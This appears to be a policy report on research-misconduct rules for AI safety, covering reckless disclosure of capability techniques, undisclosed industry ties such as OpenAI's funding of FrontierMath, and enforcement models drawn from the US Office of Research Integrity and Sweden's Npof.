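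Much depends on guidance that the funding agencies had 120 days to publish. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) required projects already flagged as potentially dangerous to stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place.

AI safety has no agreed list of dangerous outcomes. Conjecture's list of presumed infohazards is a start, but an item such as "a new technique that trains them faster" would cover even a technique that cut training time by 1%. A field-wide list would need numerical thresholds. For example, it might cover any method that cuts the computing power needed to reach a given test score by at least a fifth, in models above a stated size. An investigator could then measure whether a method met the threshold, even if researchers disagreed about where to set it.

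### How to show that the researcher knew

The biological policy also offers a way to prove what someone knew. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and a scientist who deliberately answers falsely can lose their funding.

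An AI conference or funder could ask similar questions about training costs and outside review. If an author wrote that her method had no effect on costs, an investigator could compare that answer with her test results. The training trick has no such form, so the investigator would have to rely on messages, drafts and colleagues' memories, and a professional body usually couldn't force anyone to provide them.

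A more basic problem is that the sample offence requires a researcher to know of a risk, and people dispute whether that risk exists. The rule would therefore punish people who take the danger seriously and spare those who dismiss it. A researcher who thinks faster AI progress will cure diseases and do little harm could publish a post knowing that it will speed up progress. She wouldn't know of a risk of serious harm, because she doesn't believe there is one. A colleague who fears AI might publish the same method after a week of anxious messages to friends, and those messages would be enough to convict him.

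One remedy is to ask what a reasonable researcher would have known. That would turn the offence into negligence, which the federal rules don't treat as misconduct. The panel would also have to decide whether a reasonable researcher would regard AI progress as dangerous.

A better remedy is to make the offence procedural. Researchers would commit a breach if they released a kind of result they knew was on a list, without getting it cleared. An investigator would need to establish what the result was, whether the researcher knew of the requirement and whether anyone had cleared the release. The investigator would not have to predict the future of AI, and the same rule would apply to people who are optimistic about AI and people who are worried about it. But the rule would also catch people who released harmless results, and it would be fair only to those who had agreed to the list or belonged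 to an organisation that had. Calling such a breach reckless would also be misleading.

### How far researchers agree about misconduct

A misconduct finding that rests on accepted practices is easier to defend if researchers agree about what is serious. A Dutch survey suggests they don't fully agree even about the traditional offences. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* (Pet, Tijdink and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 332 doctoral candidates in science and medicine at Leiden University about the 61 standards in the Dutch code of research conduct. Each candidate rated about half the standards, classing a breach of each as a minor shortcoming, a questionable research practice or research misconduct.

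| Standard | Share who called a breach misconduct |
|---|---|
| Don't remove or change results without justification (falsification) | 90% |
| Don't fabricate data or results | 88% |
| Credit other people's ideas, results and text (plagiarism) | 62% |
| Consider the people and animals involved, and risks to researchers and the environment | 60% |
| Present sources, data and arguments scrupulously (also linked to plagiarism) | 16% |

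The Dutch code treats both plagiarism standards as matters of misconduct. Wording probably explains some of the gap between them, since few people would guess that "scrupulous" presentation concerns plagiarism. Pet and colleagues also suspected that some respondents who didn't class fabrication as misconduct had misread the question or answered carelessly.

The result on risks to people and the environment gives some support to a reckless disclosure rule. The code normally treats a breach of that standard as a minor shortcoming, yet candidates called it misconduct nearly as often as they did a breach of the main plagiarism standard. But the standard combines several duties, including compliance with the law, and the candidates may have been thinking of cruelty to laboratory animals. They were all at one university, answered in 2022 and 2023, and rated each standard without the details of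 a case. The survey didn't ask about publishing a true result that might be dangerous. A similar survey of AI safety researchers would be a cheap first step for anyone who wants to create the offence.

### How often a panel would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate panel would make many false accusations if reckless disclosure is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 safety papers are reckless, and that a panel examines them all. It catches 80% of the reckless papers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The panel flags about 58 papers, of which eight are reckless:

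0.8 × 10 = 8

0.05 × 990 = 49.5

8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14%

About six of every seven flagged papers would therefore have been flagged wrongly. These figures are invented, but most flags will be wrong whenever the offence is much rarer than the panel's errors. A flag from this panel would fall far short of the federal "more likely than not" standard.

The panel could do better by making fewer mistakes, asking a second panel to review each flagged paper, or examining only papers that drew complaints. In the table, the second panel is assumed to be as accurate as the first and to make errors independent of the first panel's. In the last row, people are assumed to complain about 40 papers, eight of which are reckless.

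| Arrangement | Papers flagged | Reckless papers among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel examines all 1,000 papers | 57.5 | 8 | 14% |
| The same, but it wrongly flags only 1% of innocent papers | 17.9 | 8 | 45% |
| A second panel must agree | 8.9 | 6.4 | 72% |
| One panel examines only the 40 complaints | 8 | 6.4 | 80% |

Misconduct systems normally wait for allegations, so the last row describes the most realistic arrangement. It works only if papers that draw complaints are much more likely to be reckless than other papers. If companies mainly complained about papers that embarrassed them, the 40 papers might contain no more reckless ones than any other 40, and most of the panel's findings would again be wrong. The figure for a second panel is probably also too optimistic, because two groups of AI safety experts are likely to share fears and make the same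 mistakes.

An error rate of 5% may be too optimistic, given how the biosecurity board split over Fouchier's paper. Before punishing anyone, a field could test its reviewers by asking them to predict which of a year's safety papers developers would use to build more capable models. It could seal the predictions and, two years later, compare them with what developers had done. This would test only the reviewers' judgement of capability, but if they did badly at that, they could hardly be trusted to judge the harm.

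### Publishing a finding without repeating the secret

If a panel overcomes these difficulties and finds the researcher with the training trick guilty, it has to tell people without advertising the trick. The biosecurity board did something similar in 2012, when its published findings explained that the mutations let the virus spread between ferrets but didn't list the mutations. The new review body for biological research must also report its recommendations every year while leaving out sensitive information. But the board was discussing unpublished papers, whereas the training trick is already on the internet.

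If the panel names the researcher, anyone can look up her recent posts, so leaving out the post's title won't do much to hide it. Developers would also learn from the finding that experts had examined the trick and thought it powerful. An anonymous finding would avoid this, and other researchers could still learn from it what counts as reckless disclosure, but a future employer wouldn't learn that she was responsible.

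Delaying publication is probably the best compromise. The panel could notify the researcher's employer and funders in confidence, then publish its reasons once the trick was widely known among developers. It would have to delay acquittals too. If it announced them at once, people who knew about a case could take a long silence to mean that the researcher was guilty and that the trick was worth copying. Researchers the panel had cleared would then have to wait, perhaps for years, before they could say so in public.

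## Whether hiding a funder or a data deal should be misconduct

If a panel found that an evaluator had hidden a company's payment, it could publish its reasons at once, because naming a funder doesn't reveal a dangerous method. Hiding a payment would also be easier to prove than reckless disclosure, because the panel could check the contract for the payment and the paper for any mention of it. It would not need to judge how dangerous AI is.

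The harder questions are which ties matter, whom a researcher must tell, and what to do when a contract forbids disclosure. All three arose over FrontierMath.

### What happened with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced in November 2024 to measure how well AI models reason. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. A model can do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, so Epoch AI used only "new and unpublished" problems, as Meyer (2025) noted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Earlier models had solved at most 2% of them.

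The November paper didn't name OpenAI. On 20 December, about six weeks later, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2%. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI. Epoch AI apologised and set out the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

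- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems for which it gets only the questions.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.
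- The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

Most of this is embarrassing to Epoch AI, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The evidence about how OpenAI used the problems is weaker. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. A timeline by the forum user bruce also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 "at all" and had downloaded it long after fixing the training data. This denial covers more than the verbal agreement, because a company can exploit a test without training on it, for example by running it on several versions of a model and keeping the best one. Outsiders can't check the denial, but nobody appears to have published evidence against it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called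 the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", but his judgement of OpenAI's behaviour doesn't prove that it trained on the answers.

Epoch AI's statements changed too. Meyer reported that Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. The later account showed that Epoch AI could have told contributors that some AI company was involved. Besiroglu also wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, said that Epoch AI was still developing it.

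A held-out set of 50 problems can expose gross cheating but not a small advantage. A model that can solve 25.2% of such problems without having seen the answers should solve about 13 of the 50. One that can solve only 2%, and got the rest of its score from answers it had seen, should solve about one. But models that can solve 25% and 20% would differ by only 2.5 problems on average, and chance alone typically moves the result by about three. OpenAI also has the held-out questions, so in principle it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

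In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. Both the model and the problem set had changed since December, so the drop in score does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish these arrangements. It has at least partly kept that promise. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists the original contract and two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, but doesn't give the amounts.

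### FrontierMath under four rules

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so the US federal policy would not have covered it, and the British rules probably would not have either. The table shows how the case might have been decided if each rule had applied to Epoch AI.

| Rule | Paper of November 2024 | Paper as revised on 20 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP) | Not misconduct | Not misconduct |
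| Ryan Commission's misrepresentation clause | Arguable | Arguable, with less excuse |
| UK list | Probably misconduct | Unclear |
| ECAISA's disclosure principle | 0 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

Epoch AI commissioned real problems and reported real scores. It left out a sponsor and a data deal, but neither counts as "data or results" under the federal definition of research misconduct. If OpenAI had trained on the answers and presented o3's score as a fair test, someone could accuse OpenAI, rather than Epoch AI, of falsification.

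Under the Ryan Commission's clause, an accuser would have to show that an omission turned the whole paper into a significant falsehood. Omitting the funder's name is a weak basis, because it isn't the same as claiming that nobody paid. The undisclosed data deal is a stronger basis, because readers told that the problems are unpublished will probably assume that no AI developer has the answers, and OpenAI had them by the time it tested o3.

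The accuser would also have to prove intent to deceive or reckless disregard for the truth. Epoch AI's November request for permission suggests that it wanted to be open, but also that it knew the tie was important and published without mentioning it. After 20 December it had permission to name OpenAI and still said nothing about who owned the problems or held the solutions. A panel could call that reckless, or decide that a small organisation had communicated badly.

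The British wording is easier to apply because an undeclared competing interest is enough for misconduct, without proof that a reader was misled. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a test that it would use to advertise its models. The secrecy clause explains why Epoch AI left out OpenAI's name, but also shows that the omission was deliberate. The December version is harder to judge, since "support" could mean anything from free computing time to buying the entire test.

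Navaie gives separate scoring instructions for conflicts of interest. A paper gets 0 if it discloses neither funding nor conflicts, 1 if it gives the basic facts but omits privileged access, and 2 if it names every funder and relevant conflict and any access that an independent replicator would lack. Epoch AI's January account contains most of what a 2 requires, but a separate web page would not raise a paper's score unless the paper linked to it. The score does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and a low score carries no penalty.

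The verdicts differ because the rules have different purposes. FFP protects the data, the Ryan clause protects readers from false beliefs, and the British list requires a declaration whether or not anyone was misled. ECAISA is meant to let outsiders judge how much to rely on a result.

None of the four rules deals properly with the mathematicians' complaint. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for an AI company, and even a full acknowledgement in the published paper would have come too late for them. The former British duty to tell participants about sponsors came closest, but people who write test questions aren't research participants in the usual sense.

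### How US health research treats financial conflicts

American health research has a separate system for financial conflicts, under a Public Health Service regulation that dates from 1995 and became stricter in 2011. Researchers funded by the Service must tell their institution about significant financial interests related to their work. An interest is generally significant if a year's payments from one company, plus the value of any shares in it if it is publicly traded, total more than $5,000, or if the researcher holds any stake in a private company.

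An official at the institution then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, the institution must write a plan to manage the conflict before spending the grant money. It might appoint an independent monitor, require the researcher to sell the shares, or give part of the work to someone else. The institution must also make senior researchers' conflicts public, either on a website or by answering requests within five business days.

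If a researcher conceals an interest, the institution has 120 days to review the affected work for bias. When it finds bias, it must tell the funding agency and explain how it will limit the damage. For clinical research on whether a treatment is safe or effective, the institution may have to make the researcher disclose the conflict in every public presentation and request an addendum to earlier papers. The agency can also suspend the grant. None of this requires a finding of misconduct or proof that the researcher was reckless.

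This approach is appealing because having a conflict isn't an offence, so researchers have less reason to hide one, and someone can deal with it before the research begins. But the regulation concerns researchers' personal interests, and it doesn't count a salary from one's own employer. Copying the health rule would not cover the FrontierMath contract, because OpenAI paid Epoch AI as an organisation. It would also not cover the invented evaluator's secret client if the client had paid his employer.

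### Which ties to declare

Evaluators can have ties to a company without taking its money. METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported criticism of its connections after it investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Critics objected, too, to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can and has many supporters in AI safety.

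If omitting any such connection were misconduct, much of this small field could be accused. AI companies and safety officials point out that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to testing their models. A movement is also much harder to define than a payment, and a panel that investigated researchers' beliefs would deserve all of Schachman's criticism.

Money can be hard to classify too. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It has also received about $48 million since 2022 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. A reader who suspects evaluators of exaggerating the dangers of AI might care more about this funding than about a company contract. Epoch AI's public list covers donations of $70,000 or more and may omit engagements under $30,000. It could therefore omit a $25,000 contract, which is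 five times the threshold at which an individual health researcher would have to report.

A misconduct rule should cover only a short list of ties, with thresholds, and leave the rest to a disclosure form. It might apply to anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaves out of a publication that a company whose AI they are assessing:

- paid them or their organisation more than $5,000 in the past three years;
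- employs them or a member of their household, has either on its board, or has issued shares worth more than $5,000 that either of them holds directly;
- owns the test, or had access to the questions or answers that other developers did not have;
- had the right to change, delay or block the publication.

The numbers are only illustrative. Under this list, the November paper would have broken the rule by omitting both the payment and OpenAI's ownership of the test, if FrontierMath counts as an assessment of OpenAI's models. The drafters should make sure that it does. The December version would still have omitted the ownership. The METR investigator would have done nothing wrong if Christiano joined the board after METR published its findings. A former job at Anthropic would go on the form.

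"Recklessly" would mean ignoring a known risk that such a tie exists. A director who signed the contract could be guilty, but a junior author who didn't know about it would not be.

Contributors need the same information before they start work, since they can't take back a problem once a company has it. It is harder to prove what contributors were told than what a paper says, because organisers may recruit them in conversation. But the FrontierMath mathematicians signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, so Epoch AI could have given them written notice by adding a paragraph to those agreements.

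### When a contract forbids disclosure

An organisation in Epoch AI's position can refuse the contract or delay its paper until the company agrees to be named. If the contract allows, it can also say in the paper that an unnamed AI developer paid for the work and has the answers. That would have given readers most of what they needed to judge o3's score. Besiroglu later said that Epoch AI "should have pushed harder" for openness from the start.

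A secrecy clause shouldn't excuse a failure to disclose, at least in contracts signed after the rule takes effect. Otherwise, companies could defeat the rule by putting one in every contract. Rejecting this excuse would also help evaluators negotiate. An evaluator that wants to be open currently risks losing the work to a competitor that will keep quiet. If the rule bound both, the company couldn't avoid disclosure by hiring the competitor.

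That benefit depends on how many evaluators the rule covers, and a strict rule could prevent useful work. Epoch AI approached several other potential funders before making its agreement with OpenAI, so a ban on secrecy might have left the field without the benchmark. A reasonable compromise would let a company keep its name out of a paper for a fixed period, perhaps six months, as long as the paper disclosed that a developer had paid and what access that developer had.

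### How common hidden ties are

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often AI safety researchers conceal industry ties. The nearest figure comes from Navaie's audit, in which all eight papers scored zero for full reporting. But that score combines conflicts of interest with unreported failures and record-keeping, and the papers include OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, where the tie is obvious to every reader. The score is therefore almost no evidence about secret funders.

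Medicine has better evidence because US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors in a public database. Anyone can compare those reports with what the doctors declared in their papers. AI companies have no similar duty to disclose their payments to evaluators, so a researcher who wanted to count hidden ties would have to persuade companies or evaluators to share their contracts.

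Agreements about access to models and data are just as hard to study. Epoch AI is unusually open, and it lists eight engagements since 2024 with four AI developers: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It publishes test scores for competing companies while working for several of them. That isn't improper when readers know about it, but we can't tell from one organisation's disclosures how many others have similar arrangements and don't disclose them.

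### The outside auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by 31 January 2027 to review that company's compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises carry out the companies' September accord with the White House. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

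The auditors don't have to meet any stated test of independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Another commercial auditor called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump described as "morally binding".

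A misconduct rule on hidden ties would do little about the most important conflict here, because everyone will know that each company pays its own auditor. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the report discloses who paid for it. Desai suggested that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. The last two would help even when the payment is public.

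The rule could still cover facts that readers are less likely to know. In one of Desai's examples, a firm issues a favourable report on safety controls that it helped to design. The firm could declare that tie in a sentence. In another, the auditor agrees to a narrow scope and customers mistake the result for approval of the whole system. That problem is overclaiming, and a better remedy is to make auditors list the major risks they did not examine.

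Government testers would not depend on the companies' fees, but politicians can put pressure on them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, reported that the White House had asked officials at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. It also described concerns about the centre's independence. A list of company payments would not reveal that kind of tie, so a government tester would also need to disclose who outside the centre can see or change its findings before publication.

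## Who could investigate and punish, judged by the enforcement record

A rule on hidden payments needs an enforcer that can read contracts, question witnesses and withstand pressure from companies. The nearest American model is the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office that oversees misconduct cases in health research. It has federal funding and more than 30 years of experience, but it now makes only a handful of misconduct findings a year.

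### ORI's case numbers

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 446 allegations in 2025 and closed 177 matters, two of them with findings of misconduct, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In 2024 it received 713 allegations and closed 119 cases, six of them with findings, as Martin and Merrill reported in *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2026). ORI usually makes about ten findings a year. The two findings in 2025 were the fewest in any year since at least 2006, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025).

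| How the matter closed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution saw no need to investigate, and ORI agreed | 39 | 50 |
| Institution investigated and found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to make its own finding | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 119 | 177 |

The cases that ORI declined make its low number of findings look less alarming. Of the 127 cases that ORI closed in 2025 after a full investigation, the institution had found misconduct in at least 82, or about 65%. ORI declines a case when it thinks the institution's penalties are sufficient or a separate federal finding isn't warranted, so the researcher may still have lost a job. But ORI's totals don't show how many cases it declined because the penalty was adequate and how many because the evidence was weak.

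Dividing 2025's two findings by that year's 446 allegations gives 0.4%, but this is not a conviction rate. Many allegations concern research that the health rules don't cover, or acts that aren't fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. ORI also opens a case only when an institution sends it a completed investigation report, so a year's findings come largely from allegations made in earlier years. Calculating a true rate would require following one year's allegations until every case had closed.

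ORI published its first finding of 2026 in February, more than five years after the misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026). A former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma had falsified data in two grant applications, submitted in November 2019 and August 2020. By the time ORI published the finding, he had apparently been working for a company for about five years. ORI required supervision of any federally funded research he does in the next three years, which matters little to a scientist whose employer pays for his research.

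Comparisons between years are also risky. By Martin and Merrill's figures, ORI carried 38 cases into 2024, opened 117 and closed 119, which should have left 36. But ORI's 2025 report lists 231 cases continued from previous years. ORI must have counted differently, which may also explain part of the apparent rise in closures.

Staffing may explain some of the drop in findings. When ORI made only three findings in 2021, a spokesperson partly blamed staffing. Schachman put ORI's staff at about 50 in 1993, while an archived web page from March 2025 listed two dozen, and that list has since been removed from ORI's website. Retraction Watch also reported turbulence at the office during the federal job cuts of early 2025, and counted five directors in 20 years, often with long gaps between them. The current director, Sheila Garrity, took over in March 2023. An AI safety body with three employees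 could stop working altogether if one resigned.

### Institutions that investigate their own staff

ORI has no authority to investigate, so it depends on universities and other institutions to investigate their own researchers. In *Policies and Initiatives Aimed at Addressing Research Misconduct in High-Income Countries*, Resnik and Master (2013) point out that universities may want to avoid losing money or damaging their reputations. Resnik and Master think national bodies without such conflicts should oversee universities.

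Loikith and Bauchwitz (2016), in *The Essential Need for Research Misconduct Allegation Audits*, describe how NSF's inspector general criticized two universities' handling of a dispute over a paper in *Science*. A committee at North Carolina State never examined the laboratory notebooks behind the paper. The University of Colorado, which had hired one of the scientists, didn't contact key witnesses and wrongly stated that North Carolina State had exonerated the scientist. A member of the Colorado committee told a newspaper that the whistleblower had "made a career" of complaining. The inspector general's office found misconduct, but the NSF director's office reversed that finding and issued a reprimand.

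Loikith and Bauchwitz also compared whom the two federal systems catch. From 2003 to 2010, NSF's findings of fabrication and falsification named an average of 7 lead researchers and 3.25 postdocs and students a year. An earlier analysis of ORI's cases had found that junior researchers and staff were more likely than professors to face a finding. NSF's inspector general can investigate independently and issue subpoenas, and Loikith and Bauchwitz suggest that this better oversight may explain the difference. The way different fields divide up their work may also explain it, since junior staff in biomedical laboratories often produce the images and measurements that could be faked.

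A shared definition can cover different conduct depending on who enforces it. NSF and ORI both apply the federal definition of plagiarism, but the National Academies found that NSF's inspector general was more willing to consider complaints between former collaborators than ORI, which treats many of them as disputes over credit. Whether a graduate student has a case against a supervisor who takes her idea may therefore depend on which agency funded the work.

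Loikith and Bauchwitz also object that ORI trains and supports the institutions it oversees. They compare this to accounting firms that sold advice to the companies they audited, a practice that Congress restricted in 2002 after the Enron scandal. In 2025 ORI still ran a course for integrity officers and gave universities more than $1 million in research and training grants. This doesn't prove that ORI is lenient, but an AI safety body that charged companies for advice about disclosure would face the same suspicion whenever it cleared one of them.

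### The Imanishi-Kari case

Outside investigators can also get a case wrong. In 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper by Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others. Margot O'Toole, a postdoc in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, had trouble repeating some of the experiments. She couldn't reconcile the laboratory notebooks with the paper and accused Imanishi-Kari of misconduct.

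Tufts University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated and found no misconduct. ORI and a congressional committee then took up the case, and ORI found that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated and falsified data. A federal appeals panel overturned that finding in 1996, ten years after the paper appeared. Imanishi-Kari has always said that her only fault was keeping poor records. Nobody accused Baltimore of faking anything, but Resnik and Master note that the affair still damaged his career and reputation.

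If the appeals panel was right, the universities were correct to clear their colleague despite their conflict of interest, and the outside agency, which had less to lose, was wrong to find against her. Critics of self-investigation might expect the opposite. An enforcer therefore needs, besides independence, someone above it who can re-examine the evidence, which the judge in today's federal health cases doesn't do.

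### What outsiders can see

A university can dismiss an allegation before any inquiry, and almost nobody outside the university will hear of it. Loikith and Bauchwitz added up ORI's figures for 1994 to 2011 and found that 87.4% of 3,561 allegations never reached an inquiry or investigation committee. Under the rules then in force, institutions had to give ORI only yearly totals of allegations received, and had to keep detailed records only once an inquiry had begun. So two officials, typically the integrity officer and a dean, could end a case without leaving anything for others to check. NSF's inspector general lacked the same information, and told Loikith and Bauchwitz that as far as it knew, nobody was auditing these early decisions.

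Loikith and Bauchwitz propose keeping all the evidence about every allegation, along with the reasons for any dismissal, and letting independent auditors examine how institutions and ORI handled each one. The auditors would follow the US government's auditing standards and put confidential details in a restricted report. Other reviewers would check the auditors at least every three years. Colorado's state auditor had already done something similar with ethics complaints against judges. Loikith and Bauchwitz would also move ORI's investigators into the health department's inspector general's office, which has law enforcement powers and reports to Congress as well as to the department.

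The 87.4% figure doesn't show that universities suppressed valid complaints. Some allegations were frivolous, and others concerned research without federal health funding or acts that weren't misconduct. Loikith and Bauchwitz had no files on the dismissed allegations, so they couldn't estimate how many dismissals were mistakes. That missing evidence is the best argument for an audit, which would either expose a problem or clear the universities of suspicion. HHS has since rewritten the rules Loikith and Bauchwitz described, so institutions may now keep better records.

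Even when a university investigates, readers may learn of it only from a retraction. The University of Maryland found duplicated images and other problems in four studies of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The findings became public through the journals' retraction notices, according to The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026). The same month, a journal retracted a 2014 space physics paper after the University of Sydney concluded that several figures were "likely fabricated". The university had investigated the same researcher before, according to Retraction Watch's *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction* (2026).

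Journals don't always pass on what investigators find. The National Academies cite a review of 57 clinical trials in which federal drug inspectors had found serious problems, including evidence of false information in 39% of the trials. Only three of the 78 publications from those trials mentioned the problems. If an AI safety panel told a journal about a hidden payment, it couldn't assume that the paper's readers would hear about it.

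### Whether findings still hurt

ORI's findings are rare and late, but researchers have good reason to fear one. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) examines NIH grants to lead researchers whom ORI had found guilty in reports published from 1997 to 2007. Their combined NIH funding fell by 70.5%, from about $23.2 million in the five years before the reports to $6.8 million in the five years after.

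The finding may not have caused all of that fall, because the researchers' funding was already declining before ORI published it. Stern and colleagues thought university investigations might have disrupted the researchers' work, or that money trouble might have tempted some of them to cheat. The study compared each group with its own past rather than with similar researchers who faced no accusation, some of whom would also have lost grants. The totals also exclude money from companies and charities. Part of the fall may be the penalty itself, since ORI's sanctions often limit access to federal health funding.

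Publications fell by about as much. Stern and colleagues traced 54 senior authors, who published 256 papers in the three years before a misconduct finding and 78 in the three years after. Of the 44 who had published anything beforehand, 24 stopped. A few published as much as before or more, mostly people who had not fabricated or falsified data. The search relied on names and institutions, so it could have missed researchers who had moved. In a different search, which covered 35 researchers, the median researcher's output fell by 91.8%.

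These penalties work because NIH is the main public funder of American biomedical research, and few scientists can replace its money. AI safety researchers can more easily do without any single funder, because companies hire many of them and donors support others.

### Sweden's national board

Swedish employers also used to investigate their own researchers. The government came to think employers treated similar suspicions too differently, and that people doubted their verdicts because each had a reputation to protect. In 2020 it moved these decisions to a new agency, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof).

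Npof's chair must be a current or former judge, and the other members are senior researchers. Employers must send the board every case in which misconduct "can be suspected". Individuals can also report cases, and the board can open one itself. A finding of misconduct requires fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that seriously departs from good practice and was committed intentionally or through gross negligence.

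Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025) counts 32 new cases in 2024, 13 from employers and 19 from individuals. The board made 42 decisions that year. It found misconduct in 11 cases, cleared everyone in 16 and dismissed 15 without judging them. The average case took 8.3 months. In its first five years, the board made 185 decisions and found misconduct in 33 of them (18%).

Npof therefore made almost twice as many findings as ORI in 2024, in a much smaller country. The comparison favors Npof because Npof covers every field of research and its finding replaces the employer's. ORI covers only health research and adds its own finding in some of the cases where an institution has already found misconduct. But anyone can look up the outcome of every Npof case, including the ones it dismissed.

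By the end of 2024 the courts had examined 12 appeals against Npof's findings, and Npof reports that the first court fully agreed with it in eight. Higher courts then reversed some of those rulings. By 2025 the finding stood in six of the 12, one of which was still under appeal. The courts had cleared everyone who appealed in five cases and some of the people involved in the other. Some of the researchers had brought new evidence, and people presumably appeal when they think the case against them is weak. In two of the five cases, the first court agreed that the data were false but didn't think the accused were culpable. Even a board led by a judge, with access to the original data, has trouble proving someone's state of mind.

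Npof now decides whether someone is guilty, but the employer still decides what to do about it. Employers mostly respond with training and information. Formal disciplinary measures are uncommon, and most are reprimands. Splitting these decisions also slows dismissals. In April 2024 Npof found that a professor had intentionally plagiarised much of a student report. The professor appealed through three levels, and the vice-chancellor didn't ask another government board to consider dismissal until October 2025, according to Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025).

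Sweden also has trouble finding experts, and AI safety would have more trouble. Npof used outside specialists in 13 of the 27 cases it judged in 2024. Thomas Bull, then its chair, wrote that the work is demanding, does little for a specialist's career and may cause conflict with colleagues in a small field. Sometimes nobody suitable in Sweden or nearby would take a case, so the accused, most of whom were eventually cleared, waited longer.

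A board modeled on Sweden's Npof would have no authority over most AI companies. The Swedish law covers universities, public authorities and some other bodies, but not ordinary private firms. In 2024, people reported research at three private companies to Npof, which had no power to judge it.

### Who could enforce a rule in AI safety

An AI safety rule would have to rely on organisations that already control something researchers want. The table compares the main candidates.

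| Enforcer | What it can withhold | Whom it reaches | Its own conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Grants and renewals | Its grantees and applicants | It chose the grantee, and a scandal would embarrass it |
| Conference or journal | Publication and reviewing roles | Authors and reviewers | Its organisers may work with the accused or for a rival |
| Employer | Jobs and computing power | Its own staff | It owns the secrets and may be the target of the criticism |
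| Forum | Posts and accounts | People who post there | Its moderators may know both sides |
| Provider of model access | Early or unusually deep access to models | Outside testers and researchers | The testers are judging its products |

Funders are the most promising enforcers of rules against undisclosed ties to companies. The Swiss National Science Foundation already has its own integrity commission and investigation group, with rules on procedure, sanctions and the rights of the accused (Franceschi, Kohli and colleagues, *Annual report 2025*, 2026). An AI safety donor could require grantees to disclose payments from companies and to show their contracts if someone complains. This would give it the evidence to catch the evaluator who hides a company's payment, but only if he also depended on its grants.

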